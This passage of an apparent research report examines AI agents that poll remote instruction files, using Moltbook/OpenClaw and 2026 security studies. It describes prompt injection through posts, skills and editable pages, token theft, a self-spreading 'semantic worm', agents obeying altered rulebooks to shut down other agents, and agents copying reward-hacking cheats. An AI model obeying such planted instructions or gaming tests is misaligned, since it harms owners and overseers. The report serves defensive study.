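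The four-hour wait was only a written instruction in the checklist. OpenClaw's timer controlled when the agent woke, but the model had to compare the recorded time with the current time and decide whether to fetch the file. A model that misread the time could check too early or miss a check.

### From four hours to 30 minutes

Accounts of Moltbook give different polling intervals because the site changed its instructions. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared 41 copies of Moltbook's instruction files that the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had saved between 30 January and 5 March. According to their comparison, the interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February.

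OpenClaw's timer had not changed. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) already gave a 30-minute default on 13 January, and *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) found the same default in the source code in March. Moltbook had set the four-hour condition itself, and the new text changed it to match the timer.

An agent that adopted the new interval went from about six checks a day to as many as 48, and its owner paid for any extra model use. As in the invented example of 10,000 agents, the shorter interval also meant that more agents would read bad instructions before someone corrected them.

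From 5 February onwards, the fleet probably polled at a mixture of intervals, with some agents still on the old four-hour schedule. The four-hour line was in each owner's checklist, so new wording on the server didn't change it unless the agent rewrote the line. Old copies of the skill also stayed in circulation. ClawHub's *Moltbook* (2026), a scan report from OpenClaw's public collection of skills, still quoted the four-hour line in May.

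Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the files over about five weeks, including the new interval. Moltbook limited comments on 31 January and restricted new agents on 8 February. On 14 February it told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community. On 25 February it introduced a maths puzzle that agents had to solve before a post became public, and relaxed its advice about following other agents. Around 1 March it rewrote the heartbeat file, and daily posts fell by about half. These changes look like ordinary attempts to reduce spam and improve discussion. But in making them, Moltbook repeatedly changed the instructions of agents on other people's machines, and the design did not require the owners to approve the new wording.

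### Willison's warning

After quoting the standing task, Willison wrote that people had better hope Moltbook's owner "never rug pulls or has their site compromised". In cryptocurrency, a rug pull is when a project's promoters win people's trust and then turn on them. A sale of the domain raises the same problem, because the checklist entry named a web address, and whoever controlled that address controlled the instructions.

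*Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular, compared Moltbook to an "opt-in botnet" because people had deliberately connected privileged agents to one service and left them running unattended. A maintainer, or someone who had taken over the maintainer's access, could send a change to all of these agents.

The problem also came up on Moltbook. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post of 30 January in which the poster called the skill file "an unsigned binary", meaning a program with no proof of who made it. The poster asked for signed skills and a list of the permissions each skill needs. The post came from an agent's account, but people could also post through such accounts, so it may not have been the agent's own work.

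### The exposed database

On 31 January the security company Wiz told Moltbook's maintainer that strangers could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's web pages contained a database key. Publishing this kind of key is normal with Moltbook's hosting service, provided the database has rules limiting what each visitor can do. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so the key gave anyone full access.

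The database held about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which agents used to prove their identity to Moltbook. Wiz could also read 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, so Moltbook's mistake had exposed OpenAI accounts too.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC. By 23:29 Moltbook had secured the tables that held the tokens and the owners' details. An hour later Wiz found that it could still edit posts, and changed one to demonstrate this. Moltbook blocked editing 13 minutes after that and secured the last exposed tables at 01:00 on 1 February. Wiz said it had deleted all the data it accessed. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported it. Others may also have found it, since two parties did so within days of the launch.

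Moltbook also reset every token, because securing the database did not disable any that somebody had already copied. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site was offline for about 44 hours. When it returned on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

### Stolen tokens and control of the instructions

Someone with an agent's stolen token could post and send messages on Moltbook as that agent. The token did not give them access to the agent's files, its command line or its owner's email. The agent kept running on its owner's machine and fetching instructions from the same address.

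| What an outsider controls | Exposed in January 2026? | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's Moltbook token | Yes, about 1.5 million tokens | Acting as that agent on Moltbook |
| Posts in the database | Yes | Changing text that agents read in their feeds |
| The remote instruction file | No known case | Changing the tasks of every agent that fetches and follows the file |

Nobody is known to have altered the instruction file without permission. Wiz did not report gaining access to it, and tested editing only on a post. Wiz warned that an intruder could have defaced the entire website, but it is unclear from its account whether an intruder could also have changed the instruction files.

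All the changes Zerhoudi and colleagues found in the archived copies look like the site's own, which is somewhat reassuring. But only 12 of the 41 copies were of the heartbeat file. The archive would not include a hostile version that was online for an hour between two of those copies, yet every agent on a 30-minute schedule could have read it in that time.

Resetting the tokens protected the accounts but did not secure the instruction channel. The heartbeat file was at a public address and could be downloaded without logging in, so an agent locked out of Moltbook could still receive instructions from it. An agent log published by ChatBotKit (2026) records a similar case on 29 April. Moltbook refused the agent's posts, votes and comments because the agent's owner had not finished connecting the account, but the agent still fetched the latest skill instructions and browsed the feed.

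An outsider who edited a popular post could also have put a hostile instruction in front of many agents, but it would have worked only if a model mistook the post for something its owner wanted. Models do make this mistake. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that ordinary posts led more than 1,000 agent endpoints to contact Zenity's server. Irregular points out that a successful prompt injection could also become permanent. An OpenClaw agent can edit its own checklist, so it could copy a hostile instruction there from a post, and later heartbeats would treat that instruction as the owner's. An attacker could therefore give an agent a standing task without changing Moltbook's instruction file.

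### How many agents polled the file

The fleet was much smaller than the 1.5 million accounts suggest. Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind them, an average of 88 accounts each, and Moltbook had done little to stop one person from registering huge numbers with a script. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts about 185,000 active agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 agents that posted over 40 days, with a peak of 33,790 active on 11 February.

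None of these figures is a count of the agents that fetched the file. Some accounts were run by a person or a simple script and never polled anything, while some agents may have checked the file regularly without posting. As with Torpig, the best count would come from the server's log, but it would still require a way to recognise repeat visits from the same agent. Moltbook has not published such a count.

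Li tried to separate scheduled activity from human prompting by measuring how evenly each agent's posts were spaced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted at fairly regular intervals and 54.8% posted irregularly. This suggests that people were behind much of the activity, but it is weak evidence about polling, because an agent can check every four hours and post only when it finds something interesting. The change to 30 minutes also came during the 14 days Li studied, so an agent that switched schedules might have looked irregular even if nobody had prompted it.

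The fleet may have numbered in the tens of thousands at its busiest, though this is a guess based on activity. In a fleet that size, one bad file could have caused harm on many people's machines at once.

### Another skill with the same schedule

On 5 February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal described a skill called "wake-up" that used OpenClaw's heartbeat in the same way as Moltbook. The skill was presented as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), it installed a heartbeat file and had the agent process it every four hours. The agent then contacted the skill author's server for new instructions, uploaded text and checked for updates.

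The skill also directed agents to recruit others, and its server recorded which agent had recruited each new one. VirusTotal therefore called it a "semantic worm", after worms, which are malware that spreads by itself. VirusTotal thought the current content was probably an art project or a social experiment, but considered the mechanism dangerous because the author could change the instructions later. It did not report how many agents had installed the skill.

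With both "wake-up" and Moltbook's skill, an agent's behavior the following week depended on text that might not have been written yet, so a scan for malicious code would not have shown whether either was safe.

### MITRE's assessment of OpenClaw

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. On 9 February MITRE (2026) published an assessment of OpenClaw based on four cases that researchers had found or demonstrated:

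- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. They gave access to stored credentials and let the researcher run commands through the agent.
- Researchers published a harmless demonstration of a malicious skill. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, though they had used flaws in the skill collection to make it look trustworthy.
- A single click on a malicious link could let an attacker change OpenClaw's settings, turn off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the owner's computer.
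- The security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious web page could plant lasting instructions in an agent, which then took new commands from a remote server.

None of the four cases involved Moltbook's instruction file. The HiddenLayer case comes closest, because the attacker gained an agent that followed instructions from a remote server. HiddenLayer needed a prompt injection to set this up, whereas Moltbook's users had agreed to a similar arrangement when they joined.

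MITRE identified seven new techniques and concluded that the most dangerous attacks may abuse trust, settings and autonomy rather than programming errors alone. One weakness it described was that OpenClaw stored the owner's commands, text from websites and the output of skills in the same memory, with no record of how far to trust each one. As a result, text the agent had saved from a remote instruction file could later be hard to distinguish from something the owner had said.

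MITRE recommended limiting the tools an agent can use when it handles untrusted material, and having a person approve destructive actions. It listed defences against changes to the agent's own configuration as "still under investigation". In March, *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* reported a related gap. OpenClaw owners could write rules for their agents in a text file, but no fixed check in the software enforced them. The model had to interpret the rules and, if the remote file contained an instruction that an owner's rule forbade, decide which to follow.

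### The case for Moltbook's design

In the design's defence, Moltbook kept the instructions on a public web page, where Willison could read and criticise them two days after the launch. Outsiders could later date most of the changes from archived copies, which they could not do with Grok's July prompt. The ClawHub scan found a benign purpose and no clear evidence of intentional harm.

Openness helps mainly after the fact, because an agent on a 30-minute schedule may follow a new version before any person has read it. A web server can also send different text to different visitors, so an archived version may not be the one an agent received. The ClawHub scan was also limited, since it could examine the skill but not the remote file. It still rated the skill suspicious because that file could change. Snyk's *moltbook* (2026), an automated audit from March, flagged the skill for the same reason.

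Joining Moltbook was also voluntary, and Glama's guide calls the heartbeat a "gentle reminder" rather than a hard requirement. Owners could join without it and send their agents to the site only when they wanted to.

However, an owner who followed the instructions on the home page sent the agent only one message, and the agent did the rest, including editing its own checklist. That owner had agreed to join a social network but might not have known about the standing task.

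Owners who knew about the entry could easily stop the fetches by deleting it from the checklist, an ordinary text file, or asking the agent to do so. They could also turn off OpenClaw's heartbeat altogether by setting its interval to zero. Neither step undid what the agent had already done. VirusTotal found that another skill, "devinism", wrote reminders into files the agent loads in every session, and deleting the skill could leave those reminders in place. Moltbook's skill is not known to have done this, but an attacker who controlled its instruction file could have told agents to do it.

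These arguments are good reasons not to call Moltbook malware, but they are a weaker answer to Willison's worry that an honest service might change hands or lose control of its site. In a separate scan of a copy with the 30-minute interval, ClawHub suggested that owners leave the recurring task off unless they had reviewed the remote files and pinned them to a fixed version.

### Moltbook under Meta

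Moltbook did change hands after Willison's warning. Meta announced 39 days later, on 10 March, that it was buying the site (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were due to start at Meta's AI research division on 16 March, and Meta did not disclose the price (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

An agent with the standing task needed no update after the sale. Its checklist still named the same address, and Meta now controlled the instructions there. There is no sign that Meta has misused this control, and a large company probably protects its servers better than a site a few weeks old does. But owners who had trusted Schlicht with their agents' instructions were now trusting Meta, whether or not they had heard about the sale.

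Within days of the purchase, Moltbook changed its terms of service. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reported that the new terms made owners fully responsible for what their agents did. If an agent caused harm by following instructions Moltbook wrote, the terms would hold the owner responsible, even though the owner may never have seen those instructions.

The remote skill file was still in use under Meta on 29 April, when the agent in ChatBotKit's log fetched version 1.12.0 and found no changes since its last check. The log does not record a fetch of the heartbeat file. The ClawHub scan in May examined a stored copy of the skill, so it does not show that Moltbook's server was still supplying the remote file. It is unclear whether the server still does in December 2026. OpenClaw has since stopped reading the old checklist, so an updated agent will keep polling Moltbook only if the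 task has been moved to OpenClaw's new list of scheduled jobs.

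## February to November 2026: experiments on how agents respond to shared instructions

Unlike bots, agents that read the same bad instruction may respond differently. If they often do, sharing a server is less dangerous than it seems. If agents on the same model mostly respond alike, either nearly all of them will reject the instruction or almost none will. Researchers investigated this in 2026 by studying Moltbook's agents, showing agents links and false claims, and putting hostile text into skills.

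### Moltbook's agents after each change

Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared activity on Moltbook before and after each of the six changes to its instruction files. When the site limited new agents on 8 February, the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4. After the 14 February rule against promoting cryptocurrency, such posts in the main community fell from about 24,000 a day to 4,200. Daily posts halved in March after a new line told agents not to post just because time had passed.

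Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to hard limits and explicit checklist steps but ignore general advice. For example, Moltbook's files had long recommended upvoting good posts, but agents rarely did it. After upvoting became part of the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

The evidence that agents obeyed the text is weaker than these drops suggest. Moltbook's server enforced some posting limits itself, so some of the drops could have happened even if agents ignored the text. Total posting also fell in the week after the cryptocurrency rule, so cryptocurrency's share of the main community's posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. The share fell to 15% later that month, then rose to 53% after the changes of 25 February. The March checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but agents took part in about 13%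 of the threads under their own posts both before and after, at least over the four days of data.

The study also had no control group that kept the old text, and the set of active agents kept changing. Of the agents with at least five actions, 93% had become inactive by the end of the 40-day study, so comparing two weeks partly means comparing different agents.

### Zenity's links

Zenity Labs tested agents' responses more directly by publishing posts on Moltbook that linked to a harmless page on its own server and recording the visits. In less than a week, over 1,000 unique endpoints in more than 70 countries made over 1,600 visits. Of those endpoints, 468 were in the United States and 72 were in Germany.

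Zenity put its link in ordinary posts and did not change Moltbook's instruction file, so the link had less authority than a line in a file the agents' owners had told them to follow. But Zenity only asked the agents to open the link, which is normal behaviour on a social network. An agent that does so might still refuse to delete its owner's files.

Agents showed some judgement about which instructions to follow. In laboratory runs, Zenity put test posts into a saved copy of Moltbook's feed and showed it to agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The agents mostly ignored crude prompt injections. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused to broadcast a fake system update to other agents and rejected more than 14 variations on invented administrator commands.

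Zenity counted each internet address as an endpoint, so its figure has the same weaknesses as the address counts for Torpig. A person who opened the link could also look much like an agent in the log.

A bigger gap is that nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link, so the test did not measure what share of readers acted on them. New posts stayed near the top of the feed for only five to ten minutes, so most agents probably never saw them. Zenity treats its count as a lower bound on the number of active agents. The test did show that strangers' agents around the world would act on the same text.

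### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

Another case in *Agents of Chaos* more closely resembles a remote instruction file. A researcher playing an outsider persuaded an agent to write a set of rules with him and to keep a link to the document in its memory. He later edited the document to add harmful rules. When he reminded the agent to check the document, the agent followed the new rules, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from a chat server. It also gave another agent the link without being asked.

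This case involved one agent prompted by a person, so it doesn't provide a rate either. But it suggests that an agent can reject crude attacks and still be vulnerable through a document it has accepted as its own rules.

### False claims read during a heartbeat

A shared text can also mislead agents without instructing them to do anything. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a closed copy of Moltbook and connected five OpenClaw agents to it. All five ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and differed only in the personality described in their settings. During a heartbeat, an agent read a post with a false claim, such as a recommendation for a software version with a known security hole. The user then asked for advice on the same subject.

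By default, OpenClaw ran heartbeats in the same session as the user's conversation, so the post stayed in the agent's context even though the user had never seen it. When the post appeared to come from a moderator and all the comments agreed with it, the agent with a bold personality gave misleading advice in 61% of runs, compared with 17% for the sceptical agent. A short description written by their owners can therefore make agents on the same model respond quite differently to the same text.

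Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the false claim survived into a new session. It survived only when the user had asked the agent to save notes. After a casual request, agents saved the claim in 27% of runs and gave misleading advice in 18%. After an explicit request to review the session and save useful findings, they saved it in 91% and gave misleading advice in 76%. Letting the agent search the web before answering cut the rate of misleading advice from 76% to 42%. In a more realistic version, with the false post among 19 harmless ones, the same explicit request led to misleading advice in 18% of runs without web search.

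All the tests used the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged most of the answers. After a proposal on 16 February, OpenClaw began deleting heartbeat exchanges in which the agent had found nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues argue that the main problem remains, because other material from a heartbeat can still enter the user's session. They did not measure how much the change helped.

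### Hostile text in skills

A skill is more like a polled instruction file than a social-media post is, because the agent's owner installed it for the agent to follow. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-INJECT*, added hostile instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills and gave agents ordinary tasks that used them. Some instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting all the user's files. Others were harmful only in some contexts. For example, copying a document to an outside server could be an approved backup or a theft.

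With the ambiguous instructions, compliance ranged from 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. A warning that company policy prohibited the action reduced average compliance across three models from 47% to 26%. Compliance with the plainly harmful instructions ranged from 8.5% to 68.3%.

These rates do not show how similarly agents running the same model respond to the same instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 46% of the plainly harmful instructions. If each instruction works 46% of the time, about 4,600 of 10,000 agents would obey any given one. If instead 46% of the instructions always work and the rest never do, a given instruction would affect all 10,000 agents or none.

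Another test by Schmotz and colleagues helps to separate these possibilities. They tried each hostile text five times, at a different place in the skill each time, and measured the share of texts that worked at least once. If p is the overall success rate per try, that share would be 1 − (1 − p)^5 if every try had the same independent chance of working, and p if each text either always worked or always failed.

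| Model | Complied in a single run | At least once in five, if independent | At least once in five, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 99.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 99.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 95.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 93.8% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 93.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 63.6% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 57.9% | 19.4% |
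| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 35.9% | 8.3% |

For every model, the observed share is closer to the single-run rate than to the share expected from independent tries, so a text tends to have the same result each time a given model reads it. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different sets of hostile texts and different models as judges. But agents in a real fleet would all read the text at the same place in the file, which should make their responses even more alike. Schmotz and colleagues also found no significant difference when they changed the user's task, so agents doing different work for different owners may still respond alike.

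Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar conformity in harmless decisions. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited job queue all resorted to polling it many times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, but the queue accepted only 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because their contexts differ, though still less than people would.

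### Newer models and other software

Results from later in 2026 vary widely, partly because researchers used different attacks.

| Test | What the attack used | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) | Skills from SKILL-INJECT, with two tries | 62.6% for Antigravity, 77.9% for Claude Code, over 85% for Codex and DeepSeek Pro |
| *INFUSE* (2026) | Material an agent meets during a task | 19.6% on average; 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.4 |
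| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) | Technical compliance documents | 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% for GPT-4o, 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B |

Newer models are not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5 in *INFUSE*, but the small GPT-5-Nano did better than both, at 8.4%.

Whether a model resists hostile text seems to depend heavily on where it finds the text. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that models resisted all 140 handwritten attacks placed in web pages, but could fail when the hostile text was in a skill. GPT-5.4 followed one such text in 79 of 100 runs. A compromised instruction file would probably be more like the skill than the web page.

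The risk also depends on the software around the model, so two owners with the same model may face quite different risks. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) measured how often attacks planted lasting text in an agent's standing instruction file. With GPT-5.4, the attacks succeeded in 70% of 30 cases in OpenClaw and in none of 30 in another framework. In that second framework, they still succeeded in 60% of cases with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

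### Whether a mix of models would help

If agents on one model respond alike, a fleet could run several models to vary the responses. This would help less if different models make the same mistakes, as they often do on ordinary test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

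*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports error correlations on forecasting questions of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. The number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Ten agents on one model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten on different models about 2.2. Adding agents barely helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ. That is about 1.5 for a single model and 2.5 for a mix, even with 10,000 agents.

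Some of this agreement comes from the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but some correlation is expected because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the broader point that agreement is only excessive relative to a baseline, and that the result depends on which models and questions the researchers choose.

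In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of 38 models by how well their answers to the same prompts compressed together. Texts that share a lot of structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Groups of five models chosen for low similarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. They left the study of tool-using agents for future work.

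Agents in a fleet act alone rather than voting on a result, so adding a second model can limit how many agents fail but cannot correct the ones that do. If the fleet is split evenly between two models, half the agents are safe from a hostile text that works on only one model, but the mix gives no protection against a text that works on both. The text in *One Skill, Two Masters* worked on all four agent products without any changes. However, the large differences between models in *SKILL-INJECT* suggest that many cruder texts would work on only part of a mixed fleet. Mixing models is probably worthwhile for that reason, but it is a weak defence against someone who first tests a text on all the popular models.

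### Spread from one agent to another

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without polling the same server. This spread continues only if each affected agent affects at least one more on average. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an invented example with two kinds of agents. Neither kind could keep the spread going alone, but contact between them raised the growth factor to 1.092 per round, just enough to sustain it. Isolating the agents and limiting what they could store cut the factor to 0.381.

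A shared file's reach does not depend on such a threshold. As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the file reaches even agents that have no contact with one another. Keeping agents from communicating would stop the spread in Matsuoka's example but would not protect a fleet from its own instruction file.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating spreads between peers in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report any task they could not complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

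One sentence in the shared instructions also had a large effect before any agent had cheated. The sentence stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents cheated with the sentence and 4 of 68 cheated without it. The sentence was true and did not tell agents to cheat, so whoever writes a fleet's instruction file might include something similar without noticing a problem.

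Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Not all of this cheating spread from the original cheater. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, so 11% is about 21 agents, far more than the six or so that could have seen the original cheater's work. The rest faced the same faulty test, and some had watched honest neighbours fail it, which Vaid found also encourages cheating. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

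Results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one. This contrast may not hold for other Anthropic models or other tasks. Vaid cites a different study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early, and limited cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that agents pass to one another, also found that such ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned. But once the shared record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of Vaid's agents cheated despite a warning. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. It is therefore safer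 to remove the bad text from a fleet's instructions if possible, because agents may keep following it if a correction is only added below it.

### What the experiments have not tested

None of these experiments changed an instruction file that a live fleet was already polling and then counted how many agents fetched the new text and how many obeyed it. Zenity tested a live fleet but used posts instead of an instruction file, *SKILL-INJECT* tested instruction files but not on a live fleet, and Moltbook made its own changes without a control group. Matsuoka looked for a public case in which hidden instructions had led many agents to do damage together, and had found none by 5 August 2026.

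A service could run a harmless version of the missing test with its users' consent. It could add a line to its instruction file asking each agent to fetch a blank page, send the new file to a random half of the fleet and the old file to the rest, and compare the two groups in its server log. If each agent also reported its model, the service could measure how similarly agents on the same model responded and how much a mix of models reduced that similarity. The service could then remove the line and count how many agents kept fetching the page.

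## June to November 2026: skills and extensions that changed after approval

In the *SKILL-INJECT* tests, the hostile text was already in the skill when the agent first loaded it, so a careful owner could have found it by reading the file. But a skill can also be harmless when its owner approves it and change later. Several research teams studied this weakness in the second half of 2026. In October, an attacker sent an altered copy of Claude Code's extension to users of Cursor, a code editor.

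### An approval that outlasts the text

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. For a skill, the check happens when a marketplace scans it or an owner installs it, and the use happens every time an agent loads it afterwards, perhaps for months. The approval is tied to the skill's name, which stays the same when the author edits the files or somebody rewrites a page that the files link to.

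Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, divide a skill's life into creation, distribution, deployment and execution. The owner approves the skill once, at deployment. After that, it can read and write files, download code and connect to the network without further approval. The researchers consider this a weakness of the skill format as a whole, which better scanning or stricter marketplaces alone would not fix.

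Approval had clearer limits for ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. Each plugin had to list the operations it could perform and went through a review before publication, and users switched it on for one conversation at a time. A skill has no binding list of operations, so its owner never agrees to a particular set of actions. A later version can therefore start sending email without exceeding what the owner approved.

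How much a changed skill can do depends on the product that runs it. Li and colleagues point out that a skill runs in an isolated environment when developers use it on Anthropic's servers, but the same skill can have all of the user's permissions in Claude Code, which now offers isolation as an option.

### The page AIR rewrote

In June 2026 the security company AIR tested the gap with a skill built for the purpose, according to the security news site The Hacker News. The skill offered to build a web page with one of Google's design tools. AIR got it accepted into a collection of 156 skills that had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects as a mark of approval. AIR wanted to reach people without technical training, so it then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

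The skill directed agents to a web page for all its setup instructions. AIR controlled the page, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. The scanners AIR tried checked the package but not the linked page, and rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR rewrote the page to direct agents to download and run a small program. The program sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

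AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed the company's count, and a large number helped its sales because it was launching a marketplace for vetted skills. AIR counted only agents that had run the program, which is a more serious step than visiting a link, as Zenity's count measured. Neither count shows what share of agents complied.

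The method is more plausible than the number because it requires nothing unusual. Anthropic's documentation warns that a skill that fetches outside pages is risky because those pages can change after someone has vetted the skill. According to The Hacker News, real attackers had for months been submitting clean skills and hosting the harmful material on outside sites.

An agent opens a linked page when a task calls for the skill, whereas a heartbeat fetches its file on a timer. This slows the spread of a bad page. Suppose that 10,000 people have a skill and that each uses it at random moments, once every T days on average. If the bad page is online for W days, the share of agents that read it is

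1 − e^(−W/T).

With one use a week per agent, a page that is bad for one day reaches 13% of the 10,000 agents, or about 1,330. With a 30-minute heartbeat, it would reach all of them within half an hour. The slower spread helps only if somebody finds the bad page quickly. After four weeks, the page would have reached 98% of the agents, at an average of about 350 a day, which is harder to notice than 10,000 in half an hour.

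### How many skills depend on outside material

PromptArmor's *50% of AI Skills Include External Packages or URLs* examined 1,046,413 different skills from six marketplaces and found that 52.1% use an outside package or web address. A package here is ready-made software that the agent installs from a public collection. PromptArmor sells a monitoring service for such risks, so it too has a commercial interest in a high figure, but it published the breakdown behind the figure.

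The definition is broad. About 522,000 skills mention a web address, 133,000 import a package, and about 110,000 do both. Of the skills with web addresses, 65,269 contain placeholders or examples, which an agent has no reason to open, and 12,206 contain local addresses or numeric IP addresses. Many other links lead to reference documentation. An agent might read these pages for facts without treating them as instructions, though AIR's experiment also began with a link to documentation. The share of skills that take instructions from a changeable page is therefore lower than 52.1%, but PromptArmor's categories do not show how much lower.

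Other counts differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Any outside package or web address | 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills |
| January 2026 study cited by Li and colleagues | At least one of 14 kinds of security weakness | 26.1% of 42,447 skills |
| Study cited by Yang and colleagues | Skills that the researchers confirmed as malicious | 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16% |

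Even the strictest category in the table depends on who reviews the skills. The last row comes from *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, in which Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 157 skills again and agreed that 95 were malicious. They classed the rest as harmless, risky or unclear.

The samples also differ. PromptArmor took only 8,078 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection, while Yang and colleagues found 85,130 there. PromptArmor's percentage therefore mostly reflects other marketplaces, especially SkillsMP, which supplied more than 900,000 of the 1.95 million skills PromptArmor gathered before removing duplicates.

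About 46% of those 1.95 million skills were copies of others in the sample. Copies make the gap harder to close because a harmful change to a linked page can reach more agents than the repair does. If a hundred copies of a skill link to the same page, one edit to the page affects them all, but if the author removes the dangerous link from the original skill, the copies still have it.

### Skills that every scanner rated clean

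A scan gives every owner the same verdict, but owners differ in what they allow. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) studied 66,192 skill versions on ClawHub, where three scanners examine each new version and a language model evaluates their findings. They looked for skills that direct an agent to download a script (a short program) and run it in the same step. Many companies forbid this because nobody has reviewed the script.

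Taneja and Weber found 705 such skills that all three scanners and the model had rated clean. The ratings were reasonable, since most of the skills probably install a company's ordinary software. Of the 100 they checked by hand, 92 contained the forbidden step, and none of those showed signs of bad intent. But whoever controls the download address can replace the script after the scan without changing the skill's clean rating.

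The 705 skills are about 1% of the versions studied, far below PromptArmor's figure because the definition is much narrower. One publisher accounts for 506 of them, and 134 others share the remaining 199. If all 506 download from that publisher's server, they form a fleet with a single point of failure, even though each has its own name and clean rating.

Even when a skill doesn't change after approval, scanning it is of limited use in predicting what an agent will do. In a test with one agent and 39 skills, the agent ran 144 commands, and only two of them appeared word for word in the skill's documentation. About a third were of a type that did not appear in the documentation's code examples. None was of a more serious type than the documentation called for, but these were honest skills in a test environment, and a malicious author would try to get the agent to run more serious commands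 than the documentation suggests.

Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes a different kind of check, a program that examines each command just before the agent runs it. In 23 cases among 53 skills that ClawHub had cleared, an agent attempted an action that the program never permits without a person's approval. The program stopped all 23. They acknowledge that an agent with access to the command line could switch the program off, because both run on the same machine.

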